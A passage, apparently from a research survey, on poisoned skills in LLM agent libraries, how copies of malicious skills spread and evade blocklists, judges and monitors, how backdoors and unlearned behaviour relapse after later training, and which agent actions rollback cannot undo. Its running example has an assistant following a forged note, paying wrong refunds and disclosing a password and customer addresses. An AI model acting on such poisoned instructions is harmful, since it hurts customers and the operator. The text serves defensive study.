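| Poisoned records in the prompt, no skills | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| Skills made from the records | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| The same skills after deleting the records | 8 of 25 (32%) |

The paper's headline figure, that 80% of the skill-based attacks persisted, reflects a drop from ten to eight. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 94%. The figure may also be too low. SkillX stores its skills separately from the records, so deleting the records should not have affected which skill the model chose. The drop could be due to the model choosing differently on a second run.

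The test had no arm with skills from clean records only, so the 32% isn't the residual influence either. Such a control matters because, in a larger test of 47 tasks, SkillX's router (the component that picks a skill for each task) also triggered violations on three of 15 harmless tasks. That library was unusual, however, with 305 poisoned skills and only 51 clean ones.

A "violation" in these tests means that the router picked a skill that a pattern detector or the model judge flagged as harmful. No agent carried out the action. In a small extra check, the model wrote code with dangerous calls for three of four poisoned tasks and neither of two clean ones. The measure may also miss some harmful skills, because the judge flagged 98.5% of the disguised records but only 11.4% of the skills SkillX made from them. An operator who deletes the records and then scans the skill library for suspicious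 skills would therefore probably leave most of the harm in place. Tracing each skill back to its sources, as in the repair of the retailer's refund skill, doesn't depend on whether the skill looks suspicious.

Ying and colleagues also tried two defences on 15 tasks. Reviewing each skill before it entered the library left one violation, and a monitor that blocked risky actions left none. Using both left two. They suggest that the review removed some skills, so the router chose others whose actions the monitor didn't detect. That is plausible, but differences of one or two tasks could also be chance, and even with no violations in 15 tasks, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 18%. On Anything2Skill, the violation rate with the monitor was initially 85%. After the researchers added patterns for the cases it had missed, the rate was 20%, or 5% with the review as well. They haven't tested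 the expanded list of patterns on new cases.

### Copies that produce more copies

SkillX's harmful skills stayed in the library, but the experiment didn't test whether they would multiply. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *EVOMAL*, using coding agents that write a new skill for each task and use skills from a shared library as examples. They planted eight malicious skills, written to encourage copying, among 232 harmless ones. Six models then worked on 153 programming tasks. The harmful code ran only in a sealed test environment with fake credentials.

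The models copied the malicious code into new skills in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, producing 31 to 64 malicious skills per model, although the agents never ran a planted skill directly. In a control with harmless versions of the planted skills, 0.7% to 13.7% of the new skills contained similar code. When the planted skills lacked the features that encourage copying, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still reproduced them in 11.1% of tasks. That isn't clearly above the background level, since the model's control rate was 13.7%, although the two figures may not count exactly the same thing. The result therefore gives little support to Wu and colleagues' claim that the weakness exists without those features.

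To test source removal, the researchers ran five more rounds. In each round, the agent worked through all the tasks, and its new skills replaced half of the library, apart from the planted skills. The researchers kept the planted skills throughout in one arm and withdrew them after the initial round (round 0) in the other. The table shows the results after withdrawal.

| Model | Infection rate in round 5, relative to round 0 |
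|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.97 times (68% of tasks) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.19 times (29.4% of tasks) |
| Devstral Small 2 | 0.92 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.50 times |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.03 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.02 times |

Withdrawing the planted skills made no practical difference for Qwen3, whose rate was 68% without them and 66.7% with them, a gap of about two tasks. For DeepSeek and MiniMax, it almost ended the infection. The cascade had no arm that was never exposed, but Qwen3's rate in the single-round control was only 4.6%, so most of the 68% must come from the malicious skills.

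Recovery depended on which skills the agents retrieved later. Willingness to copy can't explain it, because DeepSeek recovered despite copying the planted skills more often than any other model in the first experiment. DeepSeek and MiniMax wrote narrow skills for particular tasks, and neither retrieved any of its own malicious skills in its 765 opportunities. Qwen3 and Gemma wrote general helpers that kept matching new tasks. The retailer's refund skill is also general, since the assistant loads it for every refund.

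Searching for the planted skills by name wouldn't have helped either. Wu and colleagues put the names of all the planted skills and their helper functions on a blocklist, but it caught none of 275 copies because the agents had chosen new names.

### When the copies die out

The eight planted skills are like the first cases in an epidemic. Let $R$ be the average number of copies of a harmful item that enter the library for the next round. In Wu and colleagues' account it is a product of three factors:

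$$R = q \cdot c \cdot \phi,$$

where $q$ is the number of tasks that retrieve the item in a round, $c$ is the chance that the agent copies it, and $\phi$ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. If six tasks retrieve an item, the agent copies it a third of the time, and 40% of new skills stay, $R$ is 0.8. If nine tasks retrieve it, $R$ is 1.2.

When $R$ is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last on average. Starting from $n$ items, the expected total is

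$$n + nR + nR^2 + \dots = \frac{n}{1-R}.$$

Eight seeds at $R = 0.8$ give 40 items in all, the original eight and 32 copies. If the operator deletes the seeds after the agent has copied them once, the copies will eventually die out without further intervention. But the expected number in the library falls below one only after ten rounds, and each copy can do harm until then.

When $R$ is above 1, the expected total has no limit. The infection can still die out by luck, since an item may leave no copies. If the number of copies per item follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent rare events), the chance $s$ that one seed's line dies out is the smallest solution of

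$$s = e^{R(s-1)}.$$

At $R = 1.2$, $s$ is about 0.69, so the chance that all eight lines die out is $0.69^8$, or about 5%. In roughly 95% of streams, then, deleting the seeds is not enough. Source removal is reliable only when $R$ is below 1.

This is another reason to run many streams. If a researcher plants one harmful item with $R = 1.2$ and deletes it after the first copies, the infection disappears in 69% of streams. A researcher who ran only one stream would probably conclude that deletion works.

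The result also depends on how evenly the copies are spread, because more lines die out early when a few items produce most of the copies. With a geometric distribution, which is more uneven than the Poisson, and the same average of 1.2, one line dies out with probability $1/1.2$, or 83%, and all eight die out with probability 23%. The operator therefore can't work out how likely the infection is to end by itself from the average alone.

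Wu and colleagues tried to predict each model's $R$ from its behaviour in round 0. Their estimates ranged from 1.30 to 7.33, so they predicted that the infection rate would grow in all six models, but it grew only in Qwen3 and Gemma. They estimated 5.51 for DeepSeek, but its observed infection rate fell by more than half per round on average.

The main problem was the estimate of $q$. The researchers placed each malicious copy alone in the original library and counted how many tasks retrieved it. In the cascade, that copy competed with other copies and with the agent's harmless new skills for five places in the search results. DeepSeek's copies would have matched 12.3 tasks each alone, but matched none in the full library. The estimate also assumed that agents copy their own malicious skills as often as the planted ones. Devstral did, while Qwen3, Gemma and GPT-OSS copied their own 34% to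 44% more often. An operator should therefore measure $R$ in the complete, changing system.

The formula also shows how thorough a clean-up has to be. If the operator removes a share $x$ of the copies in each round before the agent can reuse them, $R$ falls to $R(1-x)$. To make the infection shrink, the operator must remove more than a sixth of the copies when $R = 1.2$ and more than four fifths when $R = 5$. These thresholds assume that the missed copies are no more likely to spread than the others.

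### Stopping the agent from copying

Wu and colleagues' first defence, the *counter-prompt*, is meant to reduce $c$. This short instruction in the agent's permanent prompt warns that code in retrieved skills may be falsely presented as mandatory, and tells the agent to write only what the task needs. With it, at most 1.8% of tasks in the main experiment produced a malicious skill, and none of the harmful code ran. After five rounds of the cascade, the rate was at most 2.6% for every model. The highest rate in any test was 6.7%, or one task out of 15.

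A shortened version and a paraphrase of the counter-prompt worked about as well as the original, but general warnings to be careful, without the specific instruction, left DeepSeek's rate at 30% to 31%. The instruction also reduced agents' copying of harmless helpers by up to 11.7 percentage points, though it caused no statistically significant drop in completed tasks. The tests apparently used the counter-prompt from the start, so they show that it can prevent an infection but not that it would cure a library that already contains many copies.

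Filtering skills when they are stored doesn't stop an agent from running them first. In one test, a filter kept every new malicious skill out of DeepSeek's library, but the agent had run 49 of them before trying to save them. $R$ was zero even though the harmful code had run in almost a third of the tasks.

The other proposal, a signed quarantine, reduces $q$ to zero. A trusted curator signs every skill that agents can search for, and new skills from agents go into a separate store that they can't search. Wu and colleagues prove that malicious copies then have a negligible chance of being retrieved, whichever model the agent uses. The proof depends on five assumptions:

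- The search returns only skills that have a valid signature and an entry in the curator's log.
- The agent can't obtain the signing key or persuade the curator to sign its skills.
- The agent's own skills stay in quarantine.
- The guarantee doesn't cover malicious skills that were already in the signed library at the start.
- The agent can't read quarantined skills by another route, such as a memory summary, an error message or an old prompt.

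For the retailer, the last assumption would fail if the nightly tidying process summarised quarantined skills along with everything else. The third assumption would prevent the assistant from using anything it learns, so in practice a reviewer would have to promote some skills. The proof then no longer applies, but a reviewer who wrongly approves 10% of malicious copies would still cut $R$ from 1.2 to 0.12. This assumes the reviewer's mistakes are independent, but if a malicious skill looks convincing, the reviewer may approve nearly all of its copies.

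### From synthetic streams to real use

The tasks in a synthetic stream affect the result. Wu and colleagues chose 153 tasks involving common programming tools, and DeepSeek's infection rate on them was 41.8%. When they ran it on all 500 tasks in the benchmark, the rate was 25.8%. On a different benchmark, DeepSeek's rate was 24.6% and MiniMax's rose from 20.3% to 30.7%, so MiniMax now had the higher rate. The retailer could make its stream more realistic by generating customers from its own logs, but they would still behave only in ways the generator allows. The researchers also chose to change half of the library in each round. With the planted skills left in place, DeepSeek's infection rate stayed near its starting level when a quarter of the library changed per round, but reached 60.1% and was still rising when three quarters did.

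In the source-deleted arm, the researcher deletes exactly the item that caused the harm. In practice, the retailer may have received three forged notes and found only one, or it may be dealing with drift that has no single source. A study can make the test more realistic by having one team plant the fault and another search for it, although the first team can plant only the kinds of fault it has thought of.

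Simulated attackers also adapt less than real ones. When Wu and colleagues kept the planted skills in the library, they put back the same eight each round. An attacker who noticed a deletion would probably submit something different. They also tested the counter-prompt against several rewritten attacks, none of which succeeded in more than 1.3% of tasks. However, they left open what would happen if an attacker obtained the prompt's exact text and designed an attack around it.

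Even if residual influence is zero in all 30 streams, the repair could still fail in up to about 10% of new streams from the same generator (95% upper bound). This bound doesn't apply to the retailer's real customers, or to an attacker who has seen how the retailer repairs its assistant.

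## Whether a fix survives the next update

Suppose the retailer trains the adapter so that the assistant stops refunding travel kettles that customers haven't returned. The request that exposed the fault now gets the right answer, so the retailer resumes the nightly updates. A week later, the assistant is refunding unreturned travel kettles again.

The assistant may have learned the rule a second time, perhaps from conversations with wrong refunds in the rehearsal buffer, an employee's handbook that repeats the rule, or a copied skill that survived the clean-up. The retailer then has to find that source and remove it. Or the rule may never have left the weights. The repair may only have stopped the assistant from using it, and a week of ordinary training may have undone the repair. In this case, called a *relapse*, the new data is harmless, so there is no source to find.

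To tell these cases apart, the retailer can train two adapters on the week's data, the repaired one and one that never received the forged note. If both start paying the refunds, they are learning the rule from the data. If only the repaired adapter does, it has probably relapsed. The retailer should also search the data for leftover conversations, because a few could revive the rule in the repaired adapter without teaching it to the other.

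### Suppressed or gone

A behaviour is *gone* if the repaired model acts like one that never learned it, and still does as both models keep learning. It is *suppressed* if the model doesn't show the behaviour now but still has most of what is needed to produce it.

A model with two weights shows the difference. Let $a$ be how strongly the model encodes the false rule and $b$ how readily it uses its refund knowledge. Its tendency to pay wrong refunds is $a \times b$, and both weights start at 1. An ordinary update then sets $b$ to 0.8, because legitimate refunds depend on $b$.

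| Repair | $a \times b$ after the repair | $a \times b$ after the ordinary update |
|---|---|---|
| Set $b$ to 0 (suppressed) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Set $a$ to 0 (gone) | 0 | 0 |

Both repairs pass a test when first applied, but later training may undo them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. Further training on a task that needs an ability hidden this way can quickly revive it.

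Ordinary forgetting provides good evidence that behaviour can disappear while the knowledge behind it remains. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they began to train it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To test whether the knowledge remained, they trained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The training half didn't contain the answers to the test half, so a copy could answer correctly only if it had retained them. Even copies taken at the end of the new training answered 96% of the test questions correctly.

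The same researchers found that ten training examples could lower Llama 2 7B Chat's safety score from 100% to 0%. Ten refusals, none from the original safety data, brought the score back to about 99%. Confirming that these refusals revived old learning, rather than teaching the model to refuse from scratch, would require trying them on a model without safety training.

A little training may therefore restore a useful ability that an operator's model has lost. But the retailer can't conclude from a wrong-refund rate of zero that the adapter has lost the rule.

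Research on backdoors had exposed a similar gap in 2024. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, examined image classifiers after standard defences had apparently removed a backdoor. They picked out the neurons most closely linked to the backdoor and compared their activity in three models: the backdoored model $A$, the defended model $D$ and a clean model $C$. Their *backdoor existence coefficient* is an average over $N$ layers:

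$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}.$$

Here $S^{(l)}_{D,A}$ measures how similar layer $l$'s activity is in the defended and backdoored models when the input contains the trigger. If that similarity is 0.9 and the clean model's similarity to the backdoored one is 0.5, the layer scores $(0.9-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.8$. By definition, the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1.

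In the defended models, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, but the coefficient remained high. However, similar internal activity doesn't prove that the harmful behaviour will return, and calculating the coefficient requires both a clean model and the original trigger. Later studies have tested more directly for what remains of the backdoor by training the repaired model further.

### How harmless data undoes a repair

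Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied the process in networks small enough for them to read the weights. Each two-layer network learned to recognise several clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". They tested three ways of erasing one clause, each time training the network further for up to 60 passes through the data (epochs). They counted a clause as recovered when the network detected 80% of its examples.

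| How they erased the clause | Median epochs to recovery, training only on other clauses | Networks that didn't recover this way | Median epochs to recovery, training on the erased clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a task vector | 14 | 17% | 10 |
| Gradient ascent | 37 | 54% | 7 |
| Distillation without the clause | – | 100% | 17 |

A task vector is the change in weights from training on one subject, so subtracting it resembles the subtraction that failed in the one-weight example. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one, here without any examples of the unwanted clause. More than half of the networks repaired by gradient ascent never recovered, so the medians for training on other clauses must cover only the networks that did.

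Task vectors and gradient ascent had hardly changed the pattern of weights that encoded the clause. The distilled networks encoded their knowledge in a different pattern, and training them on the other clauses never brought the erased one back.

Kodama and colleagues also checked whether the weights had drifted back by chance. For the networks repaired with task vectors, they measured what share of each weight movement during the later training ran along the line between the original and the erased weights. With unrelated training data, that share averaged between 96% and 100%. For a clause with four inputs, movements in random directions would average about 42%. The network had probably learned the clauses together, so training that strengthened the others also restored the erased one. It isn't yet clear how far this applies to large models.

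For language models, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a similar possible explanation. Training on harmless text also changes the probability of other replies. If the text is more closely coupled to replies that contain the unlearned knowledge than to those that don't, training on it can make the unwanted replies more likely, even if it includes none of the deleted examples. The theory covers knowledge from fine-tuning but not from pretraining, so it could apply to the retailer's adapter.

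### Relapse in language models

Compression provides the clearest evidence of relapse, because it involves no training data from which the model could relearn. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested models after unlearning, then compressed them by storing each weight in four bits and tested them again. When the unlearning method was designed to protect the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. After compression, the average rose to 83%.

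Rounding can explain why compression can undo a repair. An unlearning method that protects other abilities tends to move each weight only slightly, so many weights round to the same four-bit value as before the repair. In-Cell Learning uses the same effect to make updates reversible. Gradient ascent without any protection seemed to survive compression only because it had already ruined the model. An operator who tests the full-precision model but deploys a compressed copy could release a fault that the tests had shown to be fixed.

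O'Brien and colleagues provide strong evidence that harmless training can undo a fix, because they had a comparison group that had never learned the material. They tested 6.9-billion-parameter models on questions about biology that could be misused. In some models, they suppressed the knowledge with circuit breaking, which trains adapters to scramble the model's internal activity on an unwanted subject. They had trained other models from scratch on data without the relevant documents. They then trained both kinds on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the scores of the models that had never learned the material didn't change, so WikiText hadn't taught the answers.

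Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, investigated which harmless data is most likely to cause a relapse. Their Llama 2 7B model had learned facts about 200 invented authors, and they made it unlearn ten of them. They then trained it on either of two sets of questions:

- questions about the same ten authors that didn't ask for their names, such as where an author was born
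- questions asking for the full names of other authors, in the same form as the questions whose answers the model had unlearned.

After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors brought back none of the names, even though the questions could contain those names. Training on questions in the same form about other people restored the names within a few updates. SCRUB, another unlearning method, suppressed the names sooner, but training on questions in the same form brought them all back.

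The researchers found that unlearning had mainly suppressed the standard phrasing of the answers, such as "The full name of the author is", and had suppressed the names less. Once harmless examples restored the phrasing, the model could produce the names again. The retailer's adapter could fail in the same way. If unlearning mostly suppresses the words "we've issued a full refund", training on any night's legitimate refunds will restore them. Conversations about toaster refunds might then do more to revive the false rule than conversations about travel kettles.

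Relapse can also happen quickly. Yoon and colleagues repeated an earlier benchmark's tests on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using 4 to 30 training steps of 16 examples each (64 to 480 examples in total). The forgotten answers came and went during training, so a single test at the end could miss the worst point. In one test, training on meaningless filler text revived knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as training on text about the books. The researchers reported the highest score at any step, which shows the worst case but overstates what a user would typically see.

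Two of their results are evidence against repairs that take little compute. Training through a LoRA adapter revived the knowledge faster than training all the weights. Models trained to refuse questions reverted much more easily than models that had undergone unlearning.

Attempts to fix a repair's side effects can also undo the repair. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), a model that had unlearned a set of news articles seemed to have become worse at answering questions in general. The researchers trained it on ordinary instructions to restore this ability, and its knowledge of the articles returned as well. The instructions were unlikely to contain the articles, but this was only one case, and it wasn't compared with a model that had never seen them.

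*SoK* (2026), a review that includes its own experiments, provides weaker evidence. It tested three unlearning methods on a Mistral 7B model, using training text that the researchers had altered to make it harder to learn from. One task seemed forgotten, but modest changes to the weights restored it. On the other two tasks, the model scored higher after unlearning than before.

### One repair after another

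A later repair is also an update, so it can disturb an earlier one. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models of up to 14 billion parameters, with up to 300 deletion requests in a row. They used 600 synthetic items of personal, copyrighted or harmful content. Their method, FIT, filters out text that repeats earlier requests, chooses a gentler form of unlearning when the model is more sensitive to a request, and changes only the most relevant quarter of the layers.

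They measured the result with a score called Forget Degree:

$$F.D. = \max\left(0,\; 1-\left|\frac{F}{F_Q}-1\right|\right).$$

$F$ combines three measures of how well the repaired model reproduces the deleted items, and $F_Q$ is the same quantity for a model trained only on the items to be kept. A score of 1 means the repaired model matches the one that never saw the deleted items. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. ALKN and O³ are earlier methods for handling repeated deletion requests, and NPO+KL is negative preference optimization with a penalty for changing other answers.

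| Method | After 60 requests | After 180 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| O³ | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| ALKN | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| NPO+KL | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These declines don't show that deleted items came back, because Forget Degree falls when a model forgets too much as well as when it remembers too much. If the never-exposed model scores 0.2, a repaired model gets a Forget Degree of 0.5 whether it scores 0.3 or 0.1. Gradient ascent got zero because it badly damaged the model, which then scored 24% on a four-option general knowledge test, about the same as guessing. Each figure also averages over all the requests so far, so good results on the next 240 items could hide the return of some of the first 60. On Qwen3 14B, FIT's score fell from 0.89 to 0.75 after 120 requests but was back at 0.89 after 300.

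Xu and colleagues also tested whether the repair to the Llama model lasted. In one test they compressed the model to four bits, and in three others they trained it further on items it was supposed to keep, on unrelated data, or on a mixture. FIT had the highest Forget Degree after compression and after training on the mixture, and was competitive with the other methods in the other two tests.

They describe a trade-off in repairs, where large changes can ruin the model and small ones can leave the old knowledge recoverable. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found a similar trade-off by varying the strength of a term meant to make unlearning more robust. At the weakest setting, attacks easily recovered the knowledge. A setting ten times stronger reduced this problem, but at a hundred times the weakest setting, the model began to lose accuracy on questions it was supposed to keep answering.

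### Repairs that held

Some repairs survive harmless training. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) also used WikiText, and its unlearned models stayed well below the original model's scores on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. This contrasts with O'Brien and colleagues' results for circuit breaking, so the model and repair method probably matter. The paper's addition to the unlearning methods was meant to make them more robust, but it generally made the models more prone to relapse in this test.

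Yoon and colleagues made their repair last longer by having GPT-4o reword the questions in many ways before unlearning. The model could no longer pass the test by suppressing one standard phrase, and after 50 unlearning steps, the names didn't return during later training. Rewording the questions also did less damage to the rest of the model. The model's average score on the authors it was supposed to remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning, although both scores are low. The retailer could similarly include wrong refunds in many wordings when it trains the adapter to avoid them.

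A more thorough approach is to move the wanted behaviour into a new network. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tried to repair an existing network as well as possible. They trained a model that knew both English and Korean to give almost exactly the same outputs as a model that had never seen Korean. When they trained both on Korean, the repaired model learned it much faster. They got the same result with arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division. A model can therefore keep most of an unwanted ability even when its answers are nearly identical to those of a model that never had it.

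They then trained a randomly initialised network to imitate the never-exposed model. This network relearned the unwanted skills about as slowly as the model it imitated. Imitating a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning also worked much better than unlearning alone, although the benefit was smaller when the unlearning had been poor. Starting from a blank network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the repaired network and letting it recover by imitation:

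$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{repaired}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to replace. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation. But the language model had only 100 million parameters.

The best result came from leaving the material out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their pretraining data with a list of suspicious terms, and in one version also used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. They then trained the filtered models on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and the models remained substantially resistant to learning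 it throughout. Fine-tuning can usually undo other safeguards within several hundred steps, often fewer.

The filtered models could still use the material when someone put it in the prompt. The retailer's assistant has the same weakness, since an adapter that never learned the rule will still follow it if the rule is in the refund skill. The retailer can get closest to O'Brien and colleagues' result for the adapter by loading $A_{10}$ and replaying the later training without the note and the wrong refunds. Approximate unlearning could temporarily repair the adapter while the replay runs.

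### Measuring what is left

Lee and colleagues' comparison suggests testing any repair by measuring how quickly the model relearns the behavior that was removed. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century psychologist, used a similar method on himself. He relearned lists of syllables that he could no longer recite, and the time he saved compared with first learning them showed that he still remembered something.

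The retailer would need a repaired model and a model that never received the harmful update. It would then:

1. give both models the same $k$ ordinary updates, after checking that none of the data contains the rule
2. run the probes after every update to see whether the behaviour returns by itself
3. make temporary copies of both models and train them on examples of the bad behaviour, counting how many each needs before it pays, say, 80% of wrong refunds on requests it hasn't seen.

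If the repaired model needs $n_{\text{repaired}}$ examples and the never-exposed model needs $n_{\text{clean}}$, the *savings* are

$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{repaired}}}{n_{\text{clean}}}.$$

If the repaired model needs 20 examples and the other needs 200, $S$ is 0.9, so most of the old learning is probably still there. If both need 200, $S$ is 0 and the test detects none of it. A model that relapses during the ordinary updates needs no examples, so $S$ is 1. A negative score means the repaired model is harder to teach than one that never learned the rule, perhaps because it now refuses too many refunds.

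The retailer needs only rough numbers, which it could get by training separate copies of each model on 5, 10, 20, 40 examples and so on. If the repaired model first fails at 20 and the never-exposed model at 320, the true numbers lie between 10 and 20 and between 160 and 320. $S$ is then between 0.88 and 0.97, which is precise enough to reject the repair. The retailer should repeat the test with different examples and several learning rates. Lee and colleagues tried several rates and used the one at which each model relearned most, because a badly chosen rate could hide knowledge that a model retains.

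In Kodama and colleagues' results, the repair that made the erased clause slower to relearn was also more likely to relapse after training on other clauses, which shows why the retailer needs both the ordinary updates and the relearning test. Their distilled networks, a reasonable stand-in for networks that never saw the erased clause, took a median of 17 epochs to learn it. Networks repaired by gradient ascent took 7, a savings of $1 - 7/17$, or 0.59, and those repaired with task vectors took 10, a savings of 0.41. Training on other clauses revived the erased one in 83% of the task-vector networks but only 46% of the gradient-ascent ones.

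Researchers have started to score unlearning methods by relearning speed. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) measures how long a model takes to relearn forgotten data and proposes a method to increase that time. But a repair designed to slow relearning could do so by making the model slow to learn anything. The retailer should check that the repaired model can still learn an unrelated harmless rule at the normal speed.

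The examples used for relearning also matter. In *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025), a few images restored what image generators had unlearned when the forgetting was shallow, but they were much less effective when the repair had replaced the unwanted concept more deeply. Because these images taught the concept again, the result is evidence of savings, not relapse.

The retailer may not have a never-exposed model, and if it had an up-to-date one, it could deploy that model instead. The savings test is therefore most useful for choosing a repair method in advance, on a synthetic stream. For a live repair, the retailer could estimate $n_{\text{clean}}$ by teaching a copy of the repaired model a similar rule it has never seen, such as refunds for unreturned rice cookers. This estimate may be too low, because any remaining trace of the kettle rule could help the model learn the new one. If so,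 the savings would look smaller than they are.

### Why the repair's tests have to stay

The tests for a repair are still needed after the assistant first passes them, because a later update can undo the repair. If each nightly update has a 2% chance of reviving the kettle rule, the repair will probably pass on the first two nights, but the chance of a relapse within 50 nights is $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. Chen and colleagues point out that a single success is enough to show that an attack works, whereas a recovery has to hold wherever the harmful influence could become active again. The retailer can't test all those situations on the day of the repair, partly because some of them don't exist yet.

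The tests for each repair should therefore join the permanent probe set and run after every update, including later repairs and changes that involve no training, such as compression. They have to run on the version customers will use. Weekly testing might be too infrequent, since in Yoon and colleagues' experiments the forgotten answers could return and disappear again within a few training steps.

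The probes should include the original request, rewordings of it, refund requests for other products in the same form, and the legitimate refund requests from the repair's own tests. The retailer has to keep all of these probes out of its training data and score each repair separately. If 30 repairs have 20 probes each and one repair fails completely while the others pass, the overall score is still 97%.

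When a probe that used to pass starts to fail, the retailer should stop the assistant from paying the affected refunds and search the latest update for the rule. If the rule is there, the retailer can remove its source and repeat the update. If it isn't, another round of the same unlearning may fail in the same way, so the retailer should replay the training from a snapshot that never contained the rule.

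## What a rollback cannot undo: actions taken and information disclosed

Suppose the retailer's repair works and lasts, and the assistant behaves as if the forged note had never arrived. Loading $A_{10}$ still does not undo what the assistant did between day 11 and day 64. The assistant paid five wrong refunds for travel kettles and emailed the false rule to 200 people who own one. It also sent the forger, who was posing as the supplier, a list of those owners' names and addresses and a password for the retailer's order system.

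In their full model, Chen and colleagues keep the agent's state, $A_t$, separate from its environment, $\mathcal{E}_t$, which includes users' requests, messages and web pages. Rolling back the assistant replaces $A_{64}$ with a repaired version of $A_{10}$ but leaves $\mathcal{E}_{64}$ unchanged.

### The output commit problem

Engineers faced this limit long before AI agents existed, in distributed systems (programs that run on several computers and exchange messages). Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) point out in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that a printer can't undo printing a character and a cash machine can't recover the money it has dispensed. Before a system sends anything outside, it must therefore ensure that it can recover the state it is sending from, whatever fails later. This is called the *output commit problem*.

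The requirement follows from their definition of a consistent state. If one program's records show that it received a message, the sender's records must show that it sent the message. When a sender rolls back to a point before it sent a message, the receiver has to roll back too. The retailer's customers can't be rolled back, so their bank statements still show refunds that the assistant has no record of paying.

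The classic solution is meant for crashes, where the sender's state was sound and the goal is to restore it. The retailer wants to abandon the state that led to the refunds, so saving that state before each payment would not have helped. It needed to check each payment before sending it, and it also needs a record of the payment somewhere the rollback doesn't touch, such as its accounts.

Incoming messages need similar care, because customers may not send them again. Elnozahy and colleagues describe the usual approach of saving each message before the program processes it. The retailer can replay later training data only if it has saved the messages this way. Both precautions take time, and the survey measures this overhead by how long each message waits and how much the whole system slows down.

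### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

How much the retailer can repair depends on the kind of action.

| Class | What the operator can restore | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The earlier state itself | A new version of a product file that nobody has used yet |
| Compensable | A roughly equivalent position, through a new action | A payment |
| Irreversible | Neither | A disclosed secret |

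The idea of compensation comes from database research. Long transactions can hold database resources and delay short ones. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

For example, an order might charge the customer's card ($T_1$), reserve a kettle ($T_2$) and book a courier ($T_3$). If the courier booking fails, the system releases the kettle ($C_2$) and refunds the charge ($C_1$):

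$$T_1,\ T_2,\ C_2,\ C_1.$$

A refund returns a customer's money, but she was without it for a while, and another customer may have found the item sold out in the meantime. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, therefore counts both how often an action took effect and how many of those effects still stand. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, two charges took effect and one still stands. Li treats the task as complete but records a duplicate.

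A purchased item may also remain usable after a refund. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the state of a purchase from what the seller delivered and what the delivered item permits. If an agent buys an access key and gets the money back, the key may still open the account.

An action's class can change over time. The retailer can cancel an email while it is queued, but not after the customer has read it. Restoring an old version of a product file fully reverses the change only if nobody acted on the new version.

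### Responding to the kettle incident

Before loading $A_{10}$, the retailer should stop the assistant from paying refunds and sending messages, cancel any pending refunds and messages, and copy the current logs somewhere safe in case the rollback overwrites them.

Next, the retailer lists the effects. The provenance record for memories can help if it also covers actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. The retailer could then trace the forged note to the refund skill and then to the five payments, without reading every conversation since day 10. Such tools are still rare, as only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism.

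A recovery system can trace an attack accurately and still leave its outside effects in place. *ANCORA* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a recovery system for ordinary web applications. The system identifies the files and database entries that a malicious request changed, loads a clean snapshot and repeats only the legitimate operations. Its recovery accuracy was 99.9% in tests with 20 attack scenarios. For outside services, it can only list which ones were contacted and help the operator notify them.

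The retailer's list leads to four different responses.

| Effect | Response |
|---|---|
| Five wrong refunds | Ask for the kettle or the money, or accept the loss |
| 200 emails containing the false rule | Send a correction and decide whether to honour the rule for people who relied on it |
| Disclosed password | Change it, end open sessions and check how anyone used it |
| Disclosed names and addresses | Tell the customers, and the regulator if the law requires it |

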